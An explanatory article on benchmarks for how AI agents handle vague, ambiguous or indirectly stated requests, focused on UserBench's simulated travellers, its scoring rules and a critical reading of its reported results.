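# Testing AI agents with ambiguous and deliberately obscured requests: UserBench and similar evaluations

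## Why a request can hide what the user wants

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It reads a request, uses tools such as a web browser, a database search or a command line, and uses the results to choose its next step. It can also write to the person who set the task. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way to check the result. A few benchmarks withhold part of what the user wants, or let the user only hint at it, and check whether the agent finds out. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), built at Salesforce AI Research and the University of Illinois, tests agents this way with simulated travellers who plan trips.

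Most agent benchmarks state the task in full. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) points out that TheAgentCompany, SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, which cover office work, software repair and tool use, all test how well an agent executes a task when it has enough information. Stating the task in full is useful because a wrong result is then the agent's fault. If the request leaves something out, a failure might mean that the agent is incompetent, or only that it guessed differently from whoever wrote the answer key.

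Real requests are often incomplete. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AM-Bench* that people may lack the time or knowledge to spell everything out. Some people ask before they have worked out what they want, and some soften a request for social reasons. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. Over half lacked critical information, and the language models tested asked about it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

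A chatbot that guesses wrong wastes one answer, but an agent goes on to act on its guess. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an assumption from an early turn shapes every later turn and may become apparent only in the final result, if at all. But each question an agent asks interrupts the user and delays the work, and too many reduce the user's confidence, so a good agent has to be selective about what it asks.

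### Missing, ambiguous and indirect

Suppose a traveller writes: "Book me a hotel in San Francisco from 5/6. I'm driving up, and I like to know the car is in good hands."

The traveller has not said how many nights, so the request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the agent needs to settle what the user wants. It is also ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more reasonable readings, because 5/6 could be 5 June or 6 May. The remark about the car is an indirect statement, which implies a requirement (parking) without stating it. In one *UserBench* conversation, the simulated traveller similarly finds it "really reassuring to know that my car is well taken care of", and the agent next searches for hotels with parking.

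A missing detail usually calls for a question, because the user knows the answer. Sometimes, though, the agent can find the answer itself, for instance in the traveller's calendar. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, distinguishes between details that an agent can infer from the user's history and those that only the user can supply. In other cases, the user may not care about the detail. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of natural language as a replacement for formal languages, calls this indifferent underspecification and gives the example of asking for any reasonable colour scheme. If the traveller doesn't mind which floor the room is on, a question about floors is a nuisance. The number of nights, however, is an outcome-critical detail, meaning that the agent reliably gets the task wrong without it.

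An agent has more options when a request is ambiguous. It can ask which date the traveller means, or infer the date from context, such as a conference invitation for 5 June. It can sometimes cover both readings, which works for a price comparison but not for a booking that can't be cancelled. Or it can pick a reading and say so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that deep research agents, which search for material and write long answers, usually stated an assumption and carried on when they noticed a gap in the query. In three of four conditions, answer quality fell more in these runs than in runs where the agent noticed nothing. The paper offers a plausible explanation, which is that the gaps agents notice may simply be bigger, so the result doesn't necessarily count against stating assumptions.

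The agent should infer from the traveller's remark about the car that they need parking. Asking "do you need parking?" would do little harm, but the traveller has already told the agent indirectly, as people do. The risk of inferring is that the agent may read too much into a remark. UserBench checked that each of its indirect statements clearly implies one preference, but hints from real people come with no such check.

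*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that missing information is harder to detect than ambiguity, because the competing readings of an ambiguous request are in the text, while nothing in the text marks an omission. This seems right for 5/6, but less so for ambiguities that depend on facts about the world, where a request can look clear until someone checks those facts, as in the Harry Potter example below.

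Huang and colleagues compared ambiguous requests with ones that had missing information. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six either the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for example, the complete request is for a precise line count. The version with an ambiguous goal is a request for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce. Over 20,160 runs, missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did, whether it affected the goal, the context or the constraints.

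Part of that difference comes from the set-up, though. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as not having finished. The paper also estimates how the agents would have done with full answers, by substituting the same system's results on the complete task wherever it had asked. On that estimate, the order reversed for goals, the gap narrowed for context, and the gap hardly changed for constraints.

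Terms vary between papers. Pu and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from underspecification roughly as above. Zhang and colleagues use the terms intent ambiguity, as in "help me work on this text", which could mean translating or summarising it, and detail absence, as in "recommend a laptop" with no budget. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) calls questions underspecified whether they have missing components or ambiguous words. Two papers that report results on "underspecification" may therefore have tested rather different things.

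### What such a test contains

To score an agent on any of this, a test needs a record of the user's full requirements, called the hidden goal, which the agent isn't shown at the start. The test also needs a way to answer the agent's questions. Many tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user. It is given the hidden goal and often follows fixed rules about what it may reveal.

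In VagueBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at around $120 per person and preferably with a private room. The model sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". If the model asks about price, the user gives the budget. If it asks about something outside these preferences, the user replies with something like "you decide for me".

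The question about price is a clarifying question, meant to find out part of the user's hidden goal. Elicitation means getting the user to reveal a requirement. It is active if the agent's question prompts the answer, and passive if the test provides the information unprompted, as UserBench does when an agent goes several turns without asking a useful question.

An agent that asks about everything would get top marks on a test made up only of vague requests. Designers therefore add controls, which are fully specified tasks that the agent should carry out without asking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a simple version based on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. It removes either the object or its destination from half of the tasks, leaving instructions like "put a mug somewhere", and keeps the other half complete. If the agent asks for clarification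 on an incomplete task, it receives the original goal and continues, so the test can record both whether it asked at the right time and whether it then succeeded.

### From search engines to agents

Research on conversational search systems goes back at least to 1987, but data for testing their clarifying questions came much later. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) introduced Qulac, to their knowledge the first dataset of clarifying questions for search. In their opening example, two people type only the word "dinosaur" but have completely different needs. Qulac splits 198 search topics into 762 facets and treats each facet as what one particular user wanted, which is effectively a hidden goal. Crowd workers wrote the questions in advance and answered them for each facet, producing over 10,000 question-answer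 pairs, because it isn't possible to collect new human answers to every question a new system might ask.

With an oracle, which always picks the most helpful question, asking a single question raised the precision of the top search result by over 170%. This is an upper bound that no real system reached. Questions also helped ambiguous queries more than "faceted" ones, in which the subject is clear but the user has not said which aspect matters. This is the opposite of what the hotel example suggests, perhaps because a search engine can return partly useful results for a broad query, while an agent cannot partly complete a booking.

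The following year, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *ConvAI3*, made the problem a public challenge called ClariQ and split it into when to ask and what to ask. Each request is labelled from 1 to 4 for how much it needs clarification. Of the 237 topics in the training data, 39 have a single meaning, and these are an early form of clear control. The organisers also warned against turning the conversation into a guessing game. In their example, a user types "Zurich zoo" and the system asks about opening hours, then about the number of elephants, which happens to be what the user wanted to know. Both questions are relevant, but no person would talk like that. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) used Qulac and ClariQ to build a simulated user that is given the underlying need and generates its own answers.

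Another line of work handles ambiguity without asking the user anything. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) collected 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. One seemingly clear question, when the first Harry Potter film came out, has two plausible answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. The system must find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to match each one. Annotators found more than one answer for over half of the questions in the development and test sets.

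That share may be inaccurate, because *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that some of the questions labelled ambiguous support only one answer as worded, and that others lack valid readings. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on only 5.1% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. Their scoring treats asking as the correct response, but by AmbigQA's own standard, a reply that gives both dates is a complete answer.

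Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, brought clarifying questions to agents with a benchmark called Intention-in-Interaction, or IN3. Their worry was what they call "fake success", where an agent appears to complete the task and has in fact missed what the user was after. GPT-4 generated the tasks from examples written by people. Human annotators, working from GPT-4's suggestions, then marked each task as vague or clear, listed what was missing from the vague ones and graded each missing detail:

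- Level 3: the agent cannot fully carry out the task without it.
- Level 2: it would help the agent serve the user better, but the agent can manage without it.
- Level 1: it is too fine or too general to matter much.

In "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the city is level 3 and the criteria for "best" are level 2.

IN3's test split has 108 tasks, 95 vague and 13 clear. The vague ones are missing an average of 3.68 details each. Of these details, 72% are level 2 and fewer than a fifth are level 3, so most of the questions an agent is expected to ask would improve the result but aren't necessary. The sample of clear tasks that Qian and colleagues published consists mostly of simple look-ups, such as the dollar–euro exchange rate or the average lifespan of a domestic cat. The distinction between vague and clear apparently depends on who makes it, since the sample also includes a request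 for the top-rated anime series of 2021, while a request for the yoga class with the best reviews is labeled vague, partly because it gives no criteria for "best".

Only 13 of the 108 tasks were clear, so a rule that called every task vague would be right 88% of the time. The model that best told vague tasks from clear ones, a small model trained for this purpose as part of the study, was right 85% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 82% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that any of these models, all long superseded, could recognise a clear request. The grading of details is more informative. People recruited for the study answered the models' questions, and GPT-4 asked about 75% of the level 3 details and 38% of the level 1 details, which suggests that it could partly tell which details mattered.

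### Two ways to hide a goal

IN3 mostly tested the clarifying conversation, and an agent carried out only ten of its tasks. Later benchmarks test both how an agent asks questions and how it carries out the task. They get their hidden goals in one of two ways.

UserBench builds each scenario around a hidden goal by combining travel preferences from a list into a trip and giving the simulated traveller indirect statements that hint at them. Pu and colleagues instead start with an existing, clear task and produce an intent-obscuring rewrite, in which details are removed, blurred or expressed indirectly while the hidden goal stays the same. Their term "obfuscation strategies" does not refer to disguising harmful requests to get them past a model's safeguards.

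When researchers rewrite an existing task to leave out detail, they can still check the result with the original method. They can also run the same agent on both versions and measure how much worse it does without the detail. A scenario built from scratch has no original to compare against, but its designers decide exactly what the user wants and how plainly the user will say it.

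## How a UserBench conversation works

Qian and colleagues built UserBench from a list of 82 travel preferences covering flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. Each preference has its own indirect statements, eleven on average and 902 in all. For example, the remark about a car being well taken care of is based on a statement that hints at hotel parking.

Each test scenario combines two to four aspects of a trip, with a random selection of the traveller's preferences for each. The digits in the scenario's name give the number of preferences for each aspect. A Travel-223 scenario, for example, has three aspects with two, two and three preferences, so the hidden goal contains seven preferences. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that turns the benchmark into a training environment called TravelGym, reports 471 test scenarios.

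### The options

Each aspect of a trip has its own list of 18 options. Three are correct, meaning they satisfy all the traveller's preferences for that aspect. Ten are wrong because they violate at least one preference, and the remaining five are what the designers call noise. The agent sees the options without these labels.

The paper illustrates this with a traveller who wants a direct business-class flight from New York to San Francisco. A direct Delta flight for $350 is correct, because it offers an upgrade for another $150. A United flight with a change of planes in Los Angeles is wrong. The noise options include a flight that takes 1,000 hours and costs a million dollars, as well as realistic but irrelevant options, such as a flight to a different city.

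The "best" of the three correct options is the one with the lowest total cost, including any extras the traveller wants. The Delta flight therefore costs this traveller $500, and an agent that hasn't found out about business class will compare the wrong prices. An agent can also go wrong by comparing only prices. In one published conversation, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, compared a hotel that cost $1,280 with parking and another that cost $1,390. The more expensive hotel was the best option, apparently because it had the kind of room the traveller liked.

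UserBench's main score gives 1 point for the best option, 0.8 for either of the other correct ones and nothing for the rest. An agent that picked at random from all 18 options would average 0.14. But many noise options are easy to rule out, and an agent that picked at random from the other 13 would average 0.20 without understanding any of the traveller's preferences.

### What the agent can do

The traveller's opening message gives the basics of the trip, such as the places and dates, but not the preferences in the hidden goal. The traveller always ends the message by saying that money is limited and asking for the cheapest option that satisfies their preferences.

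The agent then has up to 20 turns. In each turn, it makes one of three moves:

- **Search:** it looks up the options for one aspect of the trip.
- **Action:** it sends the traveller a message.
- **Answer:** it recommends one option by its ID, such as H15 for a hotel.

The agent makes all three moves through a single tool, and the conversation ends at once if it writes something without using the tool. For each move, the agent also has to record a short reason that the traveller doesn't see.

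A search must name one aspect and include every detail the scenario stores for it, such as the city and dates. GPT-4o compares the query with those details and rejects it if anything is missing or incorrect. A valid search returns the list of options with their prices, amenities and paid extras. Adding preferences to the query doesn't seem to narrow the list, so the agent has to compare the options with the preferences itself. When DeepSeek-V3, acting as the agent, repeated a search for apartments in Austin and asked for two or three bedrooms, the reply referred it to its earlier results. Every fifth search fails with a system error, even if the query is valid.

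A fixed rule checks each answer against the answer key. In the main version of the test, which the paper calls the single-choice setting, the agent can recommend only one option per aspect, but in the multi-choice setting it can keep trying. Wrong answers carry no penalty, apart from using up the agent's only attempt in the single-choice setting. In the published conversations, the agent learns immediately whether its choice was right. An agent in the multi-choice setting could therefore work through a list until it found a correct option, without asking the traveller a question.

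The agent's instructions explain that the traveller's request may be incomplete, that the traveller will often express preferences implicitly, and that the agent must ask specific questions to bring those preferences out. They also suggest searching first and asking questions afterwards. UserBench therefore measures how well an agent asks questions once it knows that it should, but not whether it would have noticed the gaps in an ordinary request.

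### How the traveller replies

GPT-4o also plays the traveller. It runs at temperature 0, a setting that makes its output as repeatable as possible. GPT-4o sorts each message from the agent into one of four types, and the type determines how the traveller replies.

| The agent's message | Example | The traveller's reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific question about a preference that the traveller has | "What exact model of the car do you like?" | A hint at that preference | 0.2 |
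| A specific question about something on which the traveller has no preference | Whether the traveller will check a suitcase | A fixed reply that they have no preference on this yet, or may have mentioned it already | 0 |
| A general question about preferences | "Do you have any preferences for the car?" | A fixed reply that the question is too vague, with a request for a more specific one | 0 |
| Anything else | How many people are going | A short, neutral reply that gives nothing away | 0 |

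Sorting the messages makes the traveller less natural. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this in the UserRL paper but argue that a benchmark needs such rules to treat every agent fairly. Without them, the traveller might reveal three preferences to one agent and only one to another that asked the same question.

In UserBench, each of the agent's messages can elicit at most one preference, even if it contains several questions. If more than one preference fits, GPT-4o picks the one most relevant to the conversation so far. Sending a long questionnaire therefore doesn't help the agent, but it doesn't necessarily hurt either. For example, Qwen3-32B asked about hotel areas, hotel amenities, types of car, cuisines and dietary restrictions in a single message, and received a hint about parking.

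GPT-4o doesn't always distinguish between specific and general questions consistently. In another published conversation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 asked about connecting flights, airlines, amenities and checked bags, and received a hint about connecting flights. It then asked about airlines, bags and amenities again, with examples, and the traveller replied that the question was too vague. Two messages later, it asked about airlines alone and learned that the traveller liked United. The traveller already had this preference when Claude asked the earlier question, so GPT-4o should have counted that question instead of rejecting it. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that UserBench records some good questions as vague.

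The agent gets the same fixed reply whether the traveller has no preference or has already mentioned one, so it can't tell which is true. If it asks directly whether a remark about the car was a hint about parking, for example, it will probably get this reply, whereas a person would just say yes.

The traveller can also be unhelpful about things that would matter in real life. DeepSeek-V3 asked how many people were going on the trip, so that it could find an apartment of the right size. The traveller wasn't sure, because the hidden goal didn't include the number of people and GPT-4o, which plays the traveller, isn't allowed to make up new preferences.

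If the agent sends three messages in a row without asking a specific question about one of the traveller's preferences, the traveller volunteers one. The program picks one of the remaining preferences at random, and GPT-4o, playing the traveller, works a hint about it into the conversation. The agent earns no reward for this preference, which counts as passively elicited.

Searches and answers don't seem to trigger this help. In the first seven turns of its conversation, DeepSeek-V3 made three searches, gave three answers and sent only one message, and the traveller volunteered nothing. So an agent that asks poor questions will eventually be told some preferences anyway, but one that barely speaks to the traveller will not.

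### An invented example

The following invented conversation follows UserBench's rules and uses a Travel-22 scenario. The traveller wants a one-way flight from Denver to Boston on 3 May and a hotel in Boston until 7 May. They would like the flight to be direct and in business class, and the hotel to include breakfast and have a rating of at least 8 out of 10. The opening message mentions none of these four preferences.

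The agent starts by searching for flights. The search is valid, so the agent receives 18 options and a reward of 0.2. It then asks whether the traveller has any flight preferences. This question is too general, so the agent gets the fixed reply and no reward. In its third turn, it asks whether a connection would be all right. The traveller says they would sooner be unpacking in Boston than hunting for a second gate. This hints that they prefer a direct flight, and the agent earns another 0.2.

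The agent next asks about airlines, on which the traveller has no preference. It then promises to look for something affordable, and the traveller says that's fine. Its third message asks if there is anything else it should know, another question that is too general. Because the agent has now sent three messages in a row without a valid question, the traveller volunteers a preference, remarking that a day always goes better when there are eggs and coffee waiting downstairs. An attentive agent will infer that the hotel should include breakfast.

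The agent now searches for hotels, earns 0.2 and is ready to answer. It chooses a direct flight for $310, the lowest fare of the three correct options. Business class on this flight costs another $260, for a total of $570. Another correct flight costs $350 plus $150 for the upgrade, or $500 in total, which makes it the best option. Because the agent never found out about business class, it receives 0.8 for the flight instead of 1. For the hotel, it chooses the cheapest one that includes breakfast, which happens to have a rating of 9 and be the best option, so the agent receives the full point.

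### How UserBench scores the conversation

The main score is the average of the scores for each aspect of the trip. The agent in the example scores (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9. In the paper's own example, an agent also scores 0.9, by finding the best hotel and a flight that is correct but not the best. In the multi-choice setting, an agent gets credit for an aspect if it gives at least one good answer, no matter how many bad ones it also gives.

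The rewards of 0.2 for searches and questions don't count towards this score. Their purpose is to provide feedback at each turn when developers use UserBench for training. For evaluation, the paper reports five other measures, each averaged over the test scenarios:

- **Best Exist Rate** is the share of aspects for which the agent chose the best option. In the example, it is one out of two, or 50%.
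- **Correct Exist Rate** is the share of aspects for which the agent chose any correct option, regardless of price. Here it is 100%.
- **Valid Search Attempt** is the share of searches that returned results. Both searches did, so it is 100%.
- **Valid Action Attempt** is the share of messages that contained a valid question. Only the question about connections qualified, so it is one out of five, or 20%.
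- **Preference Elicited** is the share of the traveller's preferences that came out during the conversation. Here it is 50%, of which 25% was active (the direct flight) and 25% was passive (the hotel breakfast).

An agent can have a high Valid Action Attempt rate while learning very little. As the paper points out, an agent that asks one good question and then stops has a rate of 100%, even if the traveller has many more preferences. The active part of Preference Elicited better measures how thoroughly the agent asked.

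Even that figure counts the traveller's hints whether or not the agent understood them. If the agent in the example had taken the remark about eggs and coffee as small talk, its Preference Elicited would still have been 50%. The only evidence that an agent understood a hint is that it later chose a suitable option, and it may do that by luck, as the agent in the example did when it found the best hotel without knowing that the traveller cared about ratings.

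The paper reproduces two successful conversations, both from Travel-444 scenarios, in which the traveller has four preferences for each aspect of the trip. Qwen3-32B chose the best hotel, and Claude Sonnet 4 the best flight, after learning only three of the four relevant preferences. An agent can therefore score well without learning everything the traveller wants, because the remaining options may happen to satisfy the preference it missed.

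The paper also measures how quickly agents find a suitable option. It multiplies the reward for an answer by 1/(i + 1), where i is the turn in which the first correct answer appears, so a correct answer is weighted by 1/3 in turn 2 and 1/9 in turn 8. This favours agents that guess correctly early on over agents that spend several turns asking questions, which partly works against the behaviour that UserBench is meant to encourage. The main score ignores timing as long as the agent answers within the 20 turns.

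### Underspecified, incremental and indirect

Qian and colleagues designed UserBench to reproduce three features of how people communicate: underspecification, indirectness and what they call incrementality, the tendency to reveal what one wants gradually.

The request is underspecified because the traveller's opening message leaves out every preference except the one for a low price. An option that violates any of the missing preferences is wrong, but the agent doesn't know what these preferences are, so it has to guess which questions are worth asking.

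Incrementality comes from the rule that each message can bring out only one preference. A Travel-444 scenario has twelve preferences, so bringing out all of them takes at least twelve messages. The agent also needs three searches and three answers, which brings the total to 18 of the 20 available turns and leaves only two for messages that bring out no preference. In a Travel-22 scenario, the same approach needs only eight turns. The turn limit may therefore partly explain a low rate of active elicitation in a large scenario, particularly if GPT-4o sometimes rejects good questions.

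The traveller's preferences also stay the same throughout. Qian and colleagues describe the goals that agents struggle with as "vague, evolving, or indirectly expressed", but in UserBench only the agent's knowledge of the goal changes. *AcCoRD* (2026), a later benchmark for shopping and travel, comes closer to an evolving goal. Like UserBench's traveller, its simulated users hold back some preferences until the agent asks about them, but they also relax certain preferences if the agent reports trouble meeting them. UserBench's traveller never has to compromise, because each list contains three options that satisfy every preference.

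The indirectness comes from the 902 prepared statements, which GPT-4o doesn't have to repeat word for word. It is instructed to use a statement as inspiration, fit it to the conversation and avoid stating the preference directly. The designers checked only the prepared statements for clarity, but the agent reads GPT-4o's version, which can be more or less obvious than the original.

Some hints in the published conversations are much vaguer than others. When Claude Sonnet 4 asked about journey times, the traveller replied, "I get restless with long layovers", and then said outright that they preferred shorter journeys even at a higher price. The traveller in Qwen3-32B's conversation was vaguer about rooms, mentioning extra space and "the option to switch things up depending on the mood", which could mean several things. But the traveller also said in the same reply that the double room at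 one of the two hotels under discussion was a good fit. The agent chose that hotel, which was the best option, in its next turn, and could do so without working out what "switch things up" meant.

Researchers can also change how indirect the traveller is by rewriting GPT-4o's instructions. *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to seek information from users, includes a version of the TravelGym instructions in which the traveller need not be very subtle and should reveal a preference clearly when the agent asks about it. An agent may do better with this traveller simply because the hints are easier to interpret.

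## What UserBench scores show

UserBench (Qian et al., July 2025) reports results for 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the results describe the agents of mid-2025. UserBench tested each model once in the single-choice setting and once in the multi-choice setting. The figures in brackets are for preferences that the agent drew out with its own questions.

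| Model | Score, single-choice | Preferences elicited (active) | Score, multi-choice | Preferences elicited (active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27% (24%) | 0.710 | 15% (13%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 30% (24%) | 0.673 | 37% (29%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 | 34% (26%) | 0.612 | 42% (31%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 32% (19%) | 0.391 | 17% (10%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.209 | 30% (16%) | 0.258 | 26% (13%) |
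| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 22% (13%) | 0.411 | 18% (11%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.198 | 23% (13%) | 0.372 | 32% (17%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.180 | 29% (11%) | 0.182 | 20% (8%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.166 | 25% (13%) | 0.283 | 20% (10%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.159 | 20% (8%) | 0.234 | 26% (8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 14% (11%) | 0.311 | 15% (12%) |

In the single-choice setting, no model reached a third of the maximum score. Claude Sonnet 4 asked the most productive questions, drawing out about a quarter of the traveller's preferences. Some of the weaker models learned more from the hints that the traveller volunteers when an agent is making no progress than from their own questions. Qwen3-8B, for example, learned 18% of the preferences from hints and 11% by asking.

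According to the paper's abstract, the models' answers "fully align with all user intents" only 20% of the time. The paper has no measure of how often an agent got a whole trip right, though this wording suggests one. The closest match to the 20% figure is the average Correct Exist Rate, which is 22% and counts each aspect of a trip separately; the average Best Exist Rate is 15%. Entirely correct trips must have been rarer than 22%. If an agent had a 22% chance of getting each aspect right, independently of the others, it would get both aspects of a two-aspect trip right only about 5% of the time.

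The abstract also states that even the best models score below 30% on active elicitation. This is true in the single-choice setting, but Claude reached 31% in the other setting.

The published numbers have two smaller problems. The test has 417 scenarios according to the text and 471 according to the table. The table is almost certainly right, since the three difficulty levels add up to 471 and the later UserRL paper has the same number. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-choice score is harder to explain. It is 0.125, while the model's Correct Exist Rate is 0.080. A correct answer earns at most 1 point, so the score should not be much higher than the rate.

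### Were the agents guessing?

Qian and colleagues attribute many of the answers to guessing, but they don't report what a guesser would score. An agent that picks at random from the 13 options that aren't noise will choose a correct one 23% of the time and average a score of (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/13 = 0.20.

Eight of the 11 models scored 0.21 or less. The test has 1,175 aspects in total, so an agent picking at random would usually average within about 0.02 of 0.20. On score alone, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and the two larger Qwen models can't be distinguished from an agent that understands nothing about the traveller. Only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude did clearly better, and their scores are too close together to rank them reliably.

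When the models chose a correct option, they picked the best one more often than chance would predict. One correct option in three is the best, so random picks among the correct options would be the best about a third of the time. The actual share was 82% for Claude, 80% for Qwen3-14B, and 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest share. Since the best option is the cheapest correct one, price probably influenced the models' choices.

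This could also explain how a model can score below 0.20. A cheap flight that lacks something the traveller wants is a wrong answer, but an agent that favours low prices may pick it more often than it would by chance. An agent also scores nothing for an aspect if it runs out of turns before answering.

An experiment with shorter option lists also tests the guessing explanation. Qian and colleagues removed some of the wrong and noise options and reran four models on only the trips with two aspects (Travel-22, Travel-33 and Travel-44). The second column below shows the expected score of an agent that ignores noise options and picks at random. These scores come from the same calculation as before, not from the paper.

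| Options besides the three correct ones | Random pick | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong, 5 noise | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.223 | 0.210 | 0.214 |
| 10 wrong, no noise | 0.200 | 0.344 | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.225 |
| 8 wrong, 2 noise | 0.236 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.203 |
| 5 wrong, 5 noise | 0.325 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.241 | 0.199 |

With five wrong options instead of ten, picking at random scores 2.6/8 = 0.325, up 0.125. GPT-4o gained only 0.02, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B gained about 0.03 each, and Qwen3-14B did slightly worse. Three of the four models ended up well below chance.

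GPT-4o's results also don't fit an agent that knows the best option for some aspects and picks at random for the rest. To match GPT-4o's score of 0.34 on the full list, such an agent would need to know the best option for 17.5% of aspects. It would then score about 0.44 on the list with five wrong options, but GPT-4o scored 0.36.

Qian and colleagues conclude that many models gained little from the shorter lists because they relied on "shallow guessing". This seems backwards if guessing means picking at random, because shortening the list helps a random guesser more than an agent that already knows the answer.

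A habit of choosing by price fits the results better. Suppose that three of the ten wrong options are cheaper than every correct one. If the researchers remove five wrong options at random, they will remove all three cheap ones only one time in twelve. Otherwise, an agent that picks the cheapest option will still choose wrongly. This is only a possible explanation, since the paper doesn't compare the prices of the models' choices. But it suggests that the agents failed in a consistent way, which a comparison with random picking can't reveal.

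### What happens when an agent can answer again

The average score across the 11 models rose from 0.22 to 0.40 in the multi-choice setting, even though the models elicited a slightly smaller share of the traveller's preferences on average (24%, down from 26%).

The clearest case is GPT-4o, whose score more than doubled, to 0.710, while the share of the traveller's preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. Claude learned 42% but scored 0.612. This order suggests that the score doesn't measure how well an agent understood the traveller. Qian and colleagues attribute the higher scores mostly to random guessing or trying many options.

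An agent could get about the same score as GPT-4o by trying five of the 13 plausible options for each aspect at random. It would find at least one correct option 80% of the time and score 0.72 on average. For a trip with three aspects, this would take three searches and 15 answers, or 18 of the 20 turns. GPT-4o was more selective, since it found the best option for 65% of aspects, compared with 38% for five random tries. It may have tried cheaper options first, or kept trying after finding a correct one.

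The two settings also give the agent different instructions. In the single-choice setting, the agent is told that it has only one answer per aspect and should therefore communicate thoroughly with the traveller before recommending anything. In the multi-choice setting, it is told instead that it may answer several times. GPT-4o may have asked less in the multi-choice setting partly because it wasn't told to communicate thoroughly, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of allowing extra answers.

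In the single-choice setting, models that uncovered more preferences by asking questions also tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.93 across the 11 models. In the multi-choice setting, the correlation was about 0.72. These correlations don't show how much of the score came from asking, because stronger models are usually better at many things, including comparing options.

### Why the agents learned so little

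The turn limit is one possible reason. It is tight in the largest scenarios even if every question succeeds, and most questions didn't. The share of messages that contained a valid question ranged from 11% for Llama 3.3 70B to 34% for Qwen3-14B. Claude's rate was 24%, or about four messages for each preference. At that rate, even the four preferences in a Travel-22 scenario would take around 16 messages, and two searches and two answers would use up the remaining turns. (This is a rough figure, since the traveller would also volunteer some preferences along the way.)

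Qian and colleagues gave the models more turns and found no consistent improvement. Some models did worse, and they found that longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic. However, they ran the experiment only on Travel-22, Travel-33 and Travel-44, where an agent that asks well needs just 8, 10 and 12 turns respectively. They left out Travel-444, where the limit is tightest. The models seem to have used their turns badly, but 20 turns may still be too few for the largest scenarios.

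Some models also stopped asking too soon. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher share of valid questions than Claude, at 28%, but uncovered only 11% of the preferences, compared with Claude's 26%. Qian and colleagues rarely saw agents keep asking questions and put off answering.

The UserBench paper also argues that models find understanding users harder than using tools, because 58% to 84% of their searches were valid, compared with 11% to 34% of their messages. These percentages aren't really comparable. The agent can write a valid search using the places and dates in the opening message, but a question is valid only if the traveller has a preference on that subject. The search figures also include the system errors that UserBench builds in.

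The paper's analysis of timing is less convincing still. It gives the average turn in which each model first found a correct option, from 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 5.0 for Claude, and interprets the smaller models' low averages as a sign that they guessed early. But an agent has to search before it can see any options, so it can't normally answer before turn 1, even if the count starts at zero. The averages also rise almost in line with the share of correct answers. A likely explanation for both is that trips without a correct answer counted as turn 0, which would make the least successful models look the fastest. If so, the averages are poor evidence of how early any model guessed.

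Qian and colleagues also ran the same scenarios repeatedly. The best score across the runs rose with each extra attempt, while the average stayed flat or fell slightly. The same agent could succeed on one attempt and fail on another, which matters to a traveller who asks only once. The researchers take the pattern to mean that the models relied on luck, but any agent whose results vary would produce it, because the best of several attempts can only stay the same or improve with more attempts, and there is no reason for the average to change.

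### Asking, interpreting and choosing

The models did worse when the traveller had more preferences for each aspect of the trip. Scores fell as Qian and colleagues added preferences without adding aspects, and were higher when the same number of preferences was spread over more aspects. For example, the models did worse with four preferences about a hotel than with two about a hotel and two about a flight.

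Qian and colleagues suggest that several preferences for the same aspect overload the model's reasoning. That may be true, but the result would look much the same if the models simply hadn't found out what the traveller wanted. Suppose an agent learns each preference with a probability of 34%, which is Claude's overall rate. If an aspect has two preferences, the agent will know both about 12% of the time, but if it has four, the agent will know all of them only about 1% of the time. Its choices will therefore get worse as the number of preferences grows, even if it reasons perfectly about the ones it knows.

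To choose well, an agent has to ask the right question, work out what the traveller's hint means and find a suitable option in the list. A low score could come from a failure at any of these steps, and UserBench's measures don't show which.

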